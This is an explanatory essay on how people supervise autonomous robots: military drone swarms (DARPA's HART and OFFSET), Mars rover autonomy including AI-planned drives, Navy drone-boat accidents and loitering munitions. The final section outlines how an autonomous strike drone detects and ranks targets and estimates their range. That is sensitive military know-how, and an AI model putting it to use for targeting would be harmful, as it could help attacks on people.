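Military researchers have long wanted one person to send out a whole group of robots and keep track of the operation, whereas Waymo's remote assistants answer questions from cars they do not watch. In the 2000s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, paid for an early attempt, the Heterogeneous Aerial Reconnaissance Team (HART). HART aimed to free soldiers from flying individual drones. A soldier with a handheld device could ask for surveillance of a neighbourhood or a road, and software then chose the drones, planned their routes, kept them from colliding and pointed their cameras. After making the request, the soldier could forget about it unless the software detected suspicious activity and sent an alert.

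HART's developers demonstrated these abilities, but a demonstration is poor evidence of how well the person in charge understands what the drones are doing. Later researchers ran experiments that measured the people as well as the machines.

### Changing the planner's priorities during a mission

The penalty per minute determined where the drone went in the mountain valley. Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested what happens when operators can change such numbers during a mission (*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, 2012). The 30 participants, students and researchers with an average age of 21, each supervised four simulated vehicles (two unarmed aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft) that searched for ten hidden targets, tracked them, and destroyed the hostile ones when the rules allowed it.

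Participants could not give orders to individual vehicles. The vehicles divided up the tasks by auction. Each one bid the amount by which a task would improve the score of its own plan, and the highest bidder took the task. Participants could add places to search and accept, reject or modify the schedule that the software proposed. Only participants could identify targets, and they had to approve every missile launch.

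The planner scored its schedules with an objective function, a formula that weights and adds up five goals: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's searches, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Goals that the operator selected as priorities got a weight of 1. Unselected goals got 0.05, except for destroying targets, which got zero. One group of participants had to use a formula that the designers had fixed in advance, another could select one priority at a time, and a third could select any combination. Everyone ran two 20-minute missions, one with constant rules of engagement and one with new rules every five minutes.

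Clare and colleagues found no significant difference between the three groups in the area searched, the targets found and tracked, or the hostile targets destroyed. The groups differed in awareness, which the experimenters measured by asking questions about the mission in a chat window and by counting how often participants correctly relabelled unknown targets after receiving new intelligence. The tick-box group relabelled targets more accurately than the fixed-formula group. It also answered the chat questions best, although its lead over the fixed-formula group narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

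The evidence for spare mental capacity is weaker. The experimenters timed how fast participants reacted to messages, assuming that people with attention to spare react sooner. The tick-box group reacted faster than the fixed-formula group to two of the four timed messages in the mission with changing rules, but the groups did not differ in the mission with constant rules.

Participants who could select only one priority changed it an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 times in the tick-box group. Having a single priority did help when the orders were simply to find targets quickly, and this group then found the most in the first five minutes. But three of its members destroyed a target while the rules forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. Every launch needed the operator's approval, so a human must have approved each of these attacks. Clare and colleagues thought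 the constant switching had probably made errors more likely, though they could not rule out inexperience or poor training.

Access to the weights therefore made operators better informed but did not improve the fleet's performance. That is still useful to anyone who worries that operators can't see or predict what their machines are doing. But access didn't make the planner transparent. One participant who used the tick boxes, the most flexible of the three interfaces, wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

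### OFFSET and the swarm of more than 300

DARPA's OFFSET programme (short for OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tested swarms, which are large groups of robots that coordinate among themselves and take direction as a group. It held six field exercises with real robots at mock towns where the US Army trains for urban combat. The robots were small drones and wheeled rovers, and the models that one team used cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. They searched for printed tags that stood for bombs, enemies, civilians and useful information. An enemy tag could "neutralize" a robot, which then had to stop its task until it reached a simulated medic.

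The last exercise took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team with its own command system. For the final joint run on 18 November, the Raytheon BBN team set out 140 vehicles and the Northrop Grumman team 181, or 321 in total. These figures come from *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) by Adams, Hamell and Walker, who worked on the Raytheon BBN team.

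The teams split the town between them that day, and two commanders shared the Raytheon BBN half, so no one person directed all 321 robots. The radio network failed repeatedly and some drones did not take off. The two commanders eventually deployed 110 vehicles from a stock of 190 that included 50 simulated ones. The evidence about what one person can do therefore comes from the earlier runs.

### One commander's workload

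Adams and colleagues studied two commanders over 12 shifts, four of which used only simulated robots because of rain. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a three-dimensional model of the town, with no direct view of the robots. Both commanders were probably close to the best operators available, since they had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017, and practised with the interface for three to eight hours a week.

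To measure workload, the experimenters fitted the commander with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software combined these readings into an overall workload score, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

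The software produced 12,181 usable scores, of which 377, or 3.1 per cent, were in the overload range. That is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. The commanders generally rated their workload lower than the software estimated.

Some of the data behind these scores were missing or unreliable. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so the experimenters could not measure visual workload and instead used an average from a model of a different task, supervising a single aircraft. That average can't rise when the display becomes hard to follow, which is a serious omission in a study of somebody watching a hundred robots. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift, and the speech recordings were missing from several. Stress also seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload, even when the commander was hardly moving.

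The average also does not show the busiest periods. On 16 November, important visitors came to watch, and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. It had 91 real vehicles ready and deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. The commander was overloaded in 16 per cent of the readings from that period. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles in all. At least 12 of these must have been simulated, and simulated robots were easier to direct because they always carried out their orders and never blocked one another.

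The commander's tasks at the worst moments may be more informative than the percentages. The highest score of the shift came at 10:07, when the commander was trying to learn which drones were still stuck above the launch area and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been neutralized. The longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds and came while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. By contrast, launching eight groups of robots at the start of the shift had taken a few seconds.

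### What helpers and plans contributed

The eight groups could launch so quickly because the team had written the mission plan beforehand and tested it in a simulator. The plan divided the mission into phases, with a virtual button to start each phase. The commander could also issue new orders, called tactics, such as "survey this building". A program called the dispatcher then selected suitable robots nearby, unless the commander named particular ones. Each robot planned its own route.

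The commander was the only person who sent orders to the swarm, but many others kept it running. Safety spotters stood in the field. Colleagues changed the drones' batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and someone walked among the landed drones with a Bluetooth device to revive the neutralized ones. Another colleague looked after the dispatcher. The experimenter relayed radio messages, and a team member told the commander which plans and tactics to use. A fire service or delivery company that ran a swarm this way would need to pay more than one person.

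Another OFFSET team divided command of its swarm and settled on five human roles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). The swarm commander set the objectives and revised the plan without directly commanding any robots, and a separate swarm operator turned the plan into tactics.

On 17 November, with gusts of 28 miles an hour, the commander launched a plan at 1:31 p.m. while the interface was receiving no position data from the robots. Drones of one older model began to fall out of the sky almost immediately. The commander could not issue new orders until the data came back. At 1:37 the commander began calling the drones of that model home, while colleagues asked for this to happen faster. More attention would not have helped, and a workload score doesn't measure this kind of failure.

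### Why a swarm is hard to correct

The OFFSET commander could at least give an order to a specific robot. A swarm in the stricter sense may have no central plan to edit, because the group's behaviour emerges from rules for how each robot responds to its neighbours. In Boids, a well-known model of flocking, each simulated animal keeps some distance from those nearby, matches their average velocity, and moves towards their average position. None of these rules specifies the flock's shape or destination. If a swarm of this kind goes to the wrong place, the operator has to work out which change to the rules, the surroundings or a few robots will redirect the group.

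Nobody can follow a hundred moving icons for long, so designers show groups, which makes individual robots harder to check. The OFFSET interface gave robots with the same tactic a common colour, and the commander had to point at a robot to see its battery level, task and whether it was still in contact. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that summary displays such as heat maps can reduce workload, but that operators often still need access to individual robots to diagnose faults.

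Timing is also difficult. A swarm needs time to settle after a command, and another command sent too early can disrupt a formation that would have corrected itself. Researchers call this neglect benevolence, because the swarm benefits from being left alone for a while. The fan-out formula assumes the opposite, that a robot's performance declines while the operator is busy elsewhere.

Suppose the rescuer has five drones in a line along a mountain track, 40 metres apart. Every ten seconds, each drone looks for the one in front and flies to a point 10 metres behind it, provided the two are within the radio range of 50 metres. The front drone goes where the rescuer sends it. If she does nothing, the others will close up in four rounds. But she sees that the line isn't moving yet, and before the first round she sends the front drone 30 metres ahead. It is now 70 metres from the second drone, which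 loses contact and stays put. The remaining three close up behind the second.

| | Positions along the track (metres) | Centre of the group |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0, 40, 80, 120, 160 | 80 |
| Just after the early command | 0, 40, 80, 120, 190 | 86 |
| Early command, once settled | 90, 100, 110, 120, 190 | 122 |
| Same command after one round, once settled | 150, 160, 170, 180, 190 | 170 |

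If she had waited one round, the second drone would have been only 10 metres behind the first. The same command would then have opened a gap of 40 metres, within radio range, and all five drones would have followed. Worse, if her display shows only the centre of the group, she cannot see that she has split the swarm. The centre advances from 80 to 86 and then to 122 metres, as if the whole swarm were obeying her.

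Something similar may have happened on 16 November. Launching many robots at once usually left some blocking each other, and the commander normally waited for them to clear. That day, with visitors watching, the commander stepped in early to get the swarm moving. Adams and colleagues recorded overload in those first minutes, and more blockages later as the commander sent out larger groups. They did not test whether waiting would have worked better, so this evidence is only suggestive.

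*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a different OFFSET interface, in which the user draws on a touchscreen to show how the rovers should spread out over an area. Plots and a map then show the swarm converging on that pattern, so the user can wait to see the result before planning the next drawing. Even after the swarm has converged, however, an individual rover may still be in the wrong place.

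### Simulated swarms in 2025 and 2026

In the five recent studies below, experimenters tested separate parts of the problem. All the robots were simulated, so no motors failed and nobody was at risk.

Hunt and colleagues tested whether people notice when one drone disappears from a swarm. Their 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload. Changing the size of the swarm by two or four drones from one clip to the next had little consistent effect on accuracy. A change of eight or more made participants less accurate when the swarm grew and more accurate when it shrank. After a small reduction, participants tended to report a higher workload than if the swarm had been that size all along, as if they still felt the effort of tracking the larger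 group. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often flag a missing drone automatically. Their task measures how well people keep track of many machines, which matters most for faults that software misses.

In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 participants helped 20 robots look for the source of a signal. The robots could find it on their own but had no information about hazards such as fire. Participants read warnings on a tablet, marked dangerous squares on a map, and swiped to push nearby robots in a chosen direction. The experimenters periodically paused the task, blanked the screen and asked questions about the situation. Afterwards, participants rated their own awareness.

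Participants whose answers showed more awareness of what was going on tended to bring the robots closer to the target, which supports the common assumption that awareness matters. Over repeated attempts, however, performance improved while awareness stayed about the same. The main measure of performance was the distance from the target to the centre of the robots that were still active. This measure excluded robots that had driven into a fire, and the researchers analysed those losses in a separate paper.

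Another way to direct a group is to drive it from its edge, a method that Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) borrowed from sheepdogs in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*. In virtual reality, 24 participants had 90 seconds to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen with a robot "dog" that the animals avoided. Participants sometimes steered the dog with a joystick and sometimes pressed buttons for "flank left", "flank right", "drive" and "stop", which left the steering to software. The software drew the smallest convex shape that enclosed the flock and found the centre. For "drive", it placed the dog just outside the flock, on the side away from the pen.

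Participants penned an average of 20 animals with the buttons, compared with 10 with the joystick. Their average workload rating fell from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale. Even so, 10 of the 24 preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining the two. A single straggler could shift the calculated centre of the flock, so the researchers had the software ignore any breakaway group of fewer than three animals. That is sensible when the score is the number of animals penned, but it means the method worked partly because the software ignored some of them. The "stop" command halted the dog, but animals near it might keep running.

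*HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for larger and more varied work, in which one operator supervises a fleet of different robots. The operator can add or cancel a mission, change its deadline or priority, or assign particular robots to it. Software forms the teams and divides up the work, and each team coordinates its own members as it discovers what needs doing. In one simulation, 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 subtasks. An operator could hardly have assigned all of those by hand, and the system is designed to make that unnecessary. The total therefore reflects the planning software at least as much as the person supervising it.

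People may also judge a swarm by the wrong things. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026) had 90 people watch teams of ten robots that had to gather at a hidden target as fast as possible. The observers rated how friendly and how capable each team seemed, and how much they would like it as a team. Both impressions predicted this preference much more strongly than the team's speed did (standardized effects of 0.74 and 0.92, against 0.12). Robots that kept farther apart seemed more competent. A second study, in which 16 people each steered one member of the swarm, did not measure which team they preferred. The observers' ratings are a reason not to treat an operator's comfort with a swarm as evidence that it is working well.

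### Directing a hundred robots without checking each one

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" Oregon State University, where Adams works, was just as confident in *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, and IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported that the commanders were overloaded only 3 per cent of the time. This hopeful view has good support. Two people took turns directing dozens of real robots through a mock town, in cold and wind and with an unreliable network, and their estimated workload was normal nearly all of the time. Before OFFSET, it was reasonable to fear that a swarm of this size would overwhelm one person.

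Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to name a universal limit on how many robots one person can direct, because it depends on the task, the interface and the behaviour of the swarm. The study doesn't establish a hundred as a general limit. Someone who had not helped to build the system might manage fewer robots, while better software might allow a person to manage more.

The commanders supervised the robots by choosing tactics for groups. The dispatcher usually chose which robots to send, and the robots chose their own routes. If a commander had wanted to check these choices and had spent five seconds looking at each of 103 vehicles, one round would have taken more than eight and a half minutes, with no time left for giving orders. At that rate, the commander would have looked at a drone with a battery life of 10 to 20 minutes only once or twice per flight.

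Whether this matters depends on what a single wrong choice can do. If one drone out of a hundred surveys the wrong roof, the team loses a few minutes of battery life. But in one shift that mixed real and simulated robots, one of the commanders had orders to launch only simulated drones, while the dispatcher was assigning both kinds indiscriminately. Launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety spotters. The commander had to select the vehicles individually, and later named this as one of two occasions that felt "red lined".

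## Mars rovers and ocean vehicles that cannot be steered live

The engineers who run NASA's Perseverance rover can't steer it, veto its turns or stop it halfway through a drive, so they can control it only through the commands they send beforehand. They would usually learn of a failure hours after it happened, whereas the OFFSET commander at Fort Campbell was calling back the remaining drones of one model about six minutes after others of that model began to fall.

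Distance is the main reason Mars rovers cannot be steered live. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres away, and a radio signal takes about 12½ minutes to travel that far, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). If an engineer saw a boulder on her screen and ordered the rover to brake, the picture would already be about 12 minutes old, and her order would take another 12 minutes to arrive.

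In practice the gap is much longer. The team normally sends commands once per Martian day, or sol, at a time when Earth is in the sky above the rover (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024, *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument*). The rover carries out the day's plan, and the team sees the results afterwards.

Seawater absorbs radio waves so strongly that ordinary signals to an underwater vehicle fade out within a few metres. Sound carries much further, at about 1.5 kilometres a second, so a command can reach a vehicle 3 kilometres away in two seconds. But an acoustic link carries very little data and often drops out, so the operator has no live picture to steer by. The vehicle has to surface to use a satellite.

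### From the day's plan to the turn of a wheel

Perseverance's scientists decide which part of the landscape to visit and which rocks to drill. Engineers called rover planners then study the terrain and lay out a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They can mark keep-out zones, and they set limits on how far the rover may tilt, how much its wheels may slip and how long it may drive.

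A program called AutoNav can choose the rover's route between waypoints. It maps the ground ahead from pairs of camera images and assesses about 1,700 possible paths, typically within 6 metres of the rover, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). AutoNav ranks the paths by factors such as travel time and roughness, then checks only a handful of the top-ranked ones for collisions, because that is the most demanding calculation and the rover's processor is slow.

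An AutoNav drive normally ends when the allotted time runs out. If the software finds no safe path, the rover stops and waits for instructions. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) records both endings as faults but describes most "no path" stops as normal, since the rover has avoided an obstacle that nobody knew about.

Perseverance's longest drive in one sol, on 19 June 2025, covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes (JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025)). Its average speed was roughly 1.5 metres a minute.

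### What counts as autonomous driving

By 11 October 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, farther than any other vehicle on another world. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* reports that the rover drove about 90 per cent of that distance with AutoNav, compared with about 5 per cent for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

Verma and colleagues count three kinds of driving as autonomous, which together made up 91 per cent of the rover's distance up to September 2024. The rover team's tables suggest that it chose where to go for only 75 per cent, when it found its own way around hazards. For another 15 per cent, it mapped the terrain as it went but followed the planners' path regardless of what the map showed. For a further 0.6 per cent, it would have stopped at a hazard but not driven around it.

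*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures, which run to December 2025. By then the rover had picked its own way around hazards for 75 per cent of the distance and followed a path sent from Earth for 23 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is a better measure than 90 per cent of how much of the route the rover chose, although somebody else had selected the points it drove between.

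### Limits that people later changed

When Perseverance landed in 2021, AutoNav could not take it up any slope steeper than 16 degrees. Engineers had derived that limit from the worst performance of a test vehicle in pure sand. The limit caused little trouble on the crater floor, but in March 2024 the rover reached steeper and rockier ground. For two months AutoNav found no acceptable path, so people had to plan every stretch by hand.

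Engineers then simulated looser limits and changed some of the settings and parts of the software. By the end of 2024, the rover had climbed slopes of more than 20 degrees while navigating on its own. The original limit had been too strict, but the only harm was lost time.

In the autumn of 2024, the planners made the opposite mistake. They expected an easy climb up a hill they called Summerland Trail because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil was much looser, and drives repeatedly ended early because the wheels slipped beyond the onboard limit, even after the team had raised it. These stops protected the rover from the planners' misjudgement. The planners eventually got the rover up the hill by heading for firmer ground to the north and sometimes driving backwards or across the slope.

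People sometimes switch off one of a rover's protections. Perseverance compares successive pictures of the ground to measure its progress and detect whether its wheels are spinning uselessly. On one 75-metre stretch, the ground was so featureless that the measurement failed 34 times, and the failures halted two drives. For the drive of 3 December 2024, the planners disabled the usual stop and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the ground had proved firm and, according to its design specifications, the rover could still free itself after 20 metres of wheel motion without moving forward. The measurements kept failing for 26 metres, then recovered when the rover reached ground with more visible detail.

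The limits that planners set also depend on the rover's estimate of its own position. If the estimate is wrong by several metres, the rover misplaces the edge of a keep-out zone by the same distance. Since February 2026, Perseverance has been able to correct its estimate by matching its pictures against a map made from orbit. The calculation runs on a commercial chip with at least 46 unreliable memory cells, so the software repeats it and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On 2 February, the first attempt failed a memory check and the next two gave identical results.

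### The rocks that AEGIS chooses

Another program, AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), chooses rocks for the rover's instruments to point at after a drive. There is often daylight and power left then, but the scientists can't choose targets themselves because they haven't yet seen pictures of the new location.

The Perseverance rover takes a picture, traces the outlines of rocks, discards unsuitable ones and ranks the rest by properties such as size, brightness, shape and distance. It then points its SuperCam instrument at the top-ranked rock. SuperCam typically fires its laser 300 times and analyses the resulting light to find out what the rock contains. Scientists set the ranking criteria and can change them with each plan. The default ranking favours pale outcrops, because bedrock in the area is usually lighter than the soil around it.

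Pointing SuperCam too close to the Sun can damage it, and its laser can pit titanium, so the laser must not hit the rover. AEGIS rules out any target that would create either danger, and it cancels an observation if the wheels or the arm have moved since it selected the rock. The rover's main software independently blocks unsafe commands. According to JPL's page on the program, AEGIS has not yet triggered this second safeguard on Perseverance.

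Francis and colleagues describe one campaign of 83 sols in which SuperCam examined 112 targets. People chose 56 of them and AEGIS chose the other 56. By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had chosen a total of 293 targets for Perseverance.

Mistakes by AEGIS do little harm. Where there is little rock, it sometimes selects a patch of soil, which the scientists can still use. On one occasion the Sun was in the picture and AEGIS found no suitable target, so the team pointed the camera away from the west on later drives.

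AEGIS has some influence on larger decisions. In one case, its measurements showed that the rocks at a site lacked the chemistry the scientists wanted, so the scientists moved on without spending time on a sample. They made that decision themselves, but their evidence came from rocks that the software had picked using a formula they had written. If a formula ranks pale rocks above dark ones, and the dark ones contain something important, the scientists might leave without learning of it.

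### Two drives planned with an AI model

In December 2025, JPL tried giving some of the rover planners' work to software. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, following waypoints generated by Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. The model used pictures taken from orbit and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then drew a continuous path between them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model assembled the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

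JPL then ran the commands through its "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars.

JPL announced that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", which is at best true of the first draft. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Pictures from the ground gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so they divided the route more finely there. Anthropic says Claude hadn't seen those pictures, while JPL says Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but Anthropic's is more specific and includes details that the company could easily have left out to make its model look more capable.

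The model drew the waypoints but took no part in the drive. The rover's own software compared possible paths as it drove on Mars. Two successful drives are not enough to show how often such a planner would make a serious mistake, or whether the engineers would catch it.

According to Anthropic, the engineers expect the model to halve the time that route planning takes. That would help a team that is short of staff. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, which reduced its size by 53 per cent, and that because of budget cuts the team could replace only 40 per cent of them. But people still have to look for the sand ripples, and if JPL used the time saved to justify a smaller team, it would weaken the review that made the experiment safe.

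### A glider that rearranged its mission

In March 2015, a group led by Brian Williams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested planning software on an underwater glider off Western Australia. A glider sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, and its wings turn some of that movement into slow forward travel. Several other robotic vehicles were mapping the same waters, so the glider had to keep out of their way.

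According to MIT's news office, the engineers gave the glider's software a list of scientific goals, time limits, and physical rules such as how far to stay above the seabed. The software could choose which places to explore and in what order, and it could drop a task that had become impossible. If another vehicle was taking longer than expected in some area, the glider could stay where it was and rearrange the rest of its mission to avoid a collision.

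Engineers had already given the glider its goals and decided which mattered most. The software looked for a schedule that would achieve the important ones within the rules. It could not invent a new goal or give up the safe distance from the seabed to collect more data, so the occasional description of the glider as having reordered its own objectives overstates what happened. The trial showed that a vehicle could replan in this way at sea, but as a demonstration it provided little evidence of how often the planner would fail on longer missions without a research ship nearby.

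### When the link goes down

Perseverance and the glider spend most of their time out of contact, and their engineers plan for this. A robot that is normally in contact needs a rule for what to do when the connection fails, called its lost-link behaviour. Any of the four common behaviours can be the wrong choice.

| Behaviour | Usually safe for | Dangerous for |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A rover on firm ground | A boat in a shipping lane, or a car at a junction |
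| Surface | A glider in open water | A vehicle under ice or beneath a ship |
| Return | A drone with a clear route home and enough battery | A drone with a ridge in the way, or whose base is a ship that has moved |
| Continue | A rover with a few hours of checked commands | A boat whose search area other vessels have since entered |

Perseverance can wait a long time for instructions with little harm. When wildfires near JPL closed the laboratory in January 2025, the team suspended the rover's operations for twelve days, Maimone and colleagues report. The stopped rover blocked no traffic, though the scientists lost time. The closure caused this pause, rather than a lost link.

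The rescue drone in the mountain valley is harder to plan for. Suppose it loses contact behind a ridge. Hovering would waste its battery, and flying straight home might take it into the rock. The rescuer might well prefer it to continue, since the walker is still missing and the drone can search without guidance. But if a rescue helicopter then enters the valley, continuing becomes the most dangerous choice. The rescuer knows about the helicopter but can't redirect the drone. She had to choose its rule for lost contact before the flight, and she can't change that rule while the link is down. In war, an enemy can also jam the link to trigger whatever behaviour the engineers chose.

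### The drone boats off California

The US Navy had two accidents with autonomous boats in the summer of 2025. In July, it was testing several of them off California when one stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another boat hit the stalled one on its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. David Jeans reported the collision for Reuters, which had obtained videos of it. The boats were made by two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the first boat as motionless and adrift and the second as approaching at high speed.

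Weeks earlier, in a separate test, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out and he declined medical attention, according to the Reuters report in Taiwan News.

A person with direct knowledge of both accidents told Reuters that software failures and human error caused them. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. This account comes from a single anonymous source, and the Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment, so it is unclear who could have ordered the second boat to stop in July or whether they tried. People were watching and knew something was wrong with the first boat, but nobody stopped the second in time.

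Stopping did not make the stalled boat safe, because other boats were still moving around it. The earlier accident is perhaps more worrying, because a person towing a boat reasonably assumes that its engine will stay off, and the captain had no protection when it started.

Reuters also reported, citing unnamed people, that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. A Pentagon spokesperson defended the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach" (The Independent). That defence has some merit, because tests are meant to expose faults and a collision between two empty boats can do so without endangering a crew. It is less convincing for the accident that put a man in the water.

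### Why limits set in advance suit a rover

Speed makes the largest difference. In December 2025, a signal took about 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. At its usual pace, Perseverance would cover about 60 metres in the 40 minutes between sending a picture and receiving a reply. A boat travelling at 30 knots covers the same distance in four seconds. The boat's operators have a far quicker link, but in those four seconds they must notice a problem, understand it and send a command. The rover also moves slowly enough to examine the ground every few metres and stop before it reaches anything it can't classify.

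Hardly anything on Mars moves except wind-blown dust, so a path that was clear when the rover photographed it will still be clear when the rover drives along it. The boats, however, shared the water with other drones and with people in support craft, and robotaxis share junctions with pedestrians and other vehicles. A limit such as "stay out of this area" is much less useful when the thing to avoid is moving.

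Perseverance also has a single operator, which wrote much of the rover's software and can test it on a near-duplicate on Earth. In the California tests, by contrast, the Navy was combining boats and software from different companies, and the connection between them was reportedly among the things that failed. Buying from several suppliers has advantages, but even if each supplier builds sensible limits into its own part, nobody may have checked what happens when the parts conflict.

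With a single rover, JPL's team can review each plan and study each unexpected stop before the next drive. The Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month, and nobody could review every movement of a fleet that size. The Navy would have to approve general rules and rely on them in many places at once, as Waymo did with dark traffic signals.

None of this guarantees a rover's safety. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out, and stopping did not help once it was stuck. But when Perseverance meets something unexpected, it usually stops, and its team looks at new pictures and decides what to try the next day.

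The Perseverance team is also willing to leave useful features off. When it installed new driving software in August 2025, it couldn't finish testing how the software drove because engineers had removed some motors from the duplicate rover for endurance tests. The team disabled the untested features that could be turned off, and Perseverance drove without them for months.

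## Armed drones sent to search an area for a target

Like the Perseverance rover, some armed drones go to places that nobody has inspected up close. Reviewing a rover's choices the next day is often sufficient, but these drones' searches end in an explosion, so a review the next day is too late for anyone they have hit.

These drones, called loitering munitions, are small aircraft that carry explosives and can circle over an area until a target appears. Soldiers steer many of them by video until impact, while others select the target without human help. An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats are still negotiating what rules should cover such weapons.

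### The Harpy and its operator

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, a drone that destroys air-defence radars and has been in service since the 1990s. A crew launches it from a canister on a truck towards an area where they expect radars, without needing to know their locations. A radar must transmit to work, so the Harpy carries a receiver that compares incoming signals with a stored list of enemy radar types. When a signal matches, the drone dives at the source and its warhead explodes.

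| | What the operator knows at launch | What the operator does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which types of radar signal the Harpy will attack | Which radar it will attack, or whether it will find one |
| Place | The area it will search | Where in that area it will dive |
| Time | When it leaves and roughly how long its fuel will last | When it will attack |
| Surroundings | What earlier intelligence showed | Who will be standing near the radar |

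In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who once worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, compared the Harpy with the HARM, an American anti-radar missile. Both home in on a radar's signal, but the HARM stays in the air for only about four and a half minutes, so it is of little use unless the pilot already knows of a particular radar. The Harpy can search for about two and a half hours.

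The Harpy's list of signals stays the same between launch and attack, but almost everything on the ground can change. Many air-defence radars are mounted on trucks, and a truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers less than 4 kilometres during the missile's flight and 125 kilometres during the Harpy's. If an enemy crew switches its radar off, the Harpy can't find it, though this helps the attacking air force nearly as much as destroying the radar would.

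### The Swedish test of January 2026

A radar signal is fairly distinctive. Newer loitering munitions search with cameras instead, so they can attack objects that transmit nothing, but they are also much more likely to misidentify a target.

BAE Systems Bofors, a Swedish arms manufacturer, showed a weapon of this kind, the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA), at its Winter Demo in January 2026. Its target-finding software came from Scaleout Systems, which Uppsala University researchers founded in 2018. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, then flew to it and dropped an explosive on it. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

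Scaleout's own *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) gives the fullest account of the software. It describes a flight at −18 °C at a test site in Karlskoga, the home town of Bofors. (The company puts this "deep in the Swedish arctic", but Karlskoga is about as far north as Stockholm.) Tom's Hardware treats the flight as a separate demonstration. It may well have been the same one, since Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, also gave the temperature at the BAE demonstration as −18 °C. However, Scaleout's post lists the target types as a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, but no engineering vehicle. Either way, the design it describes is the best available guide to how ALMA found its target.

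### From a picture to an attack

A small image-recognition model on the drone examines about 30 pictures a second, or some 6,000 in a 200-second search, far more than a person could check. When it recognises a vehicle, it records the type, the position in the picture and a confidence score.

The drone has no sensor for measuring distance, so the software works it out from how large the vehicle looks:

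distance = focal length × real length ÷ length in the picture

Suppose the camera's focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels, and a launcher that is 8 metres long takes up 40 pixels. The launcher is then 1,000 × 8 ÷ 40, or 200 metres, away. Scaleout found that estimates from a single picture were off by 0.5 to 5 per cent. The software averages many estimates, giving more weight to higher-confidence detections, which reduced the error to one or two metres.

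The distance calculation depends on the label the model gives the object. If the model mistakes a 6-metre van for the 8-metre launcher, the van takes up 30 pixels at 200 metres and the software places it 267 metres away. Averaging doesn't correct this error, because the van will probably look just as much like a launcher in the next picture. The wrong distance would not stop the drone from hitting the van, because the software steers the final approach by the live picture, adjusting the drone's course 30 to 50 times a second.

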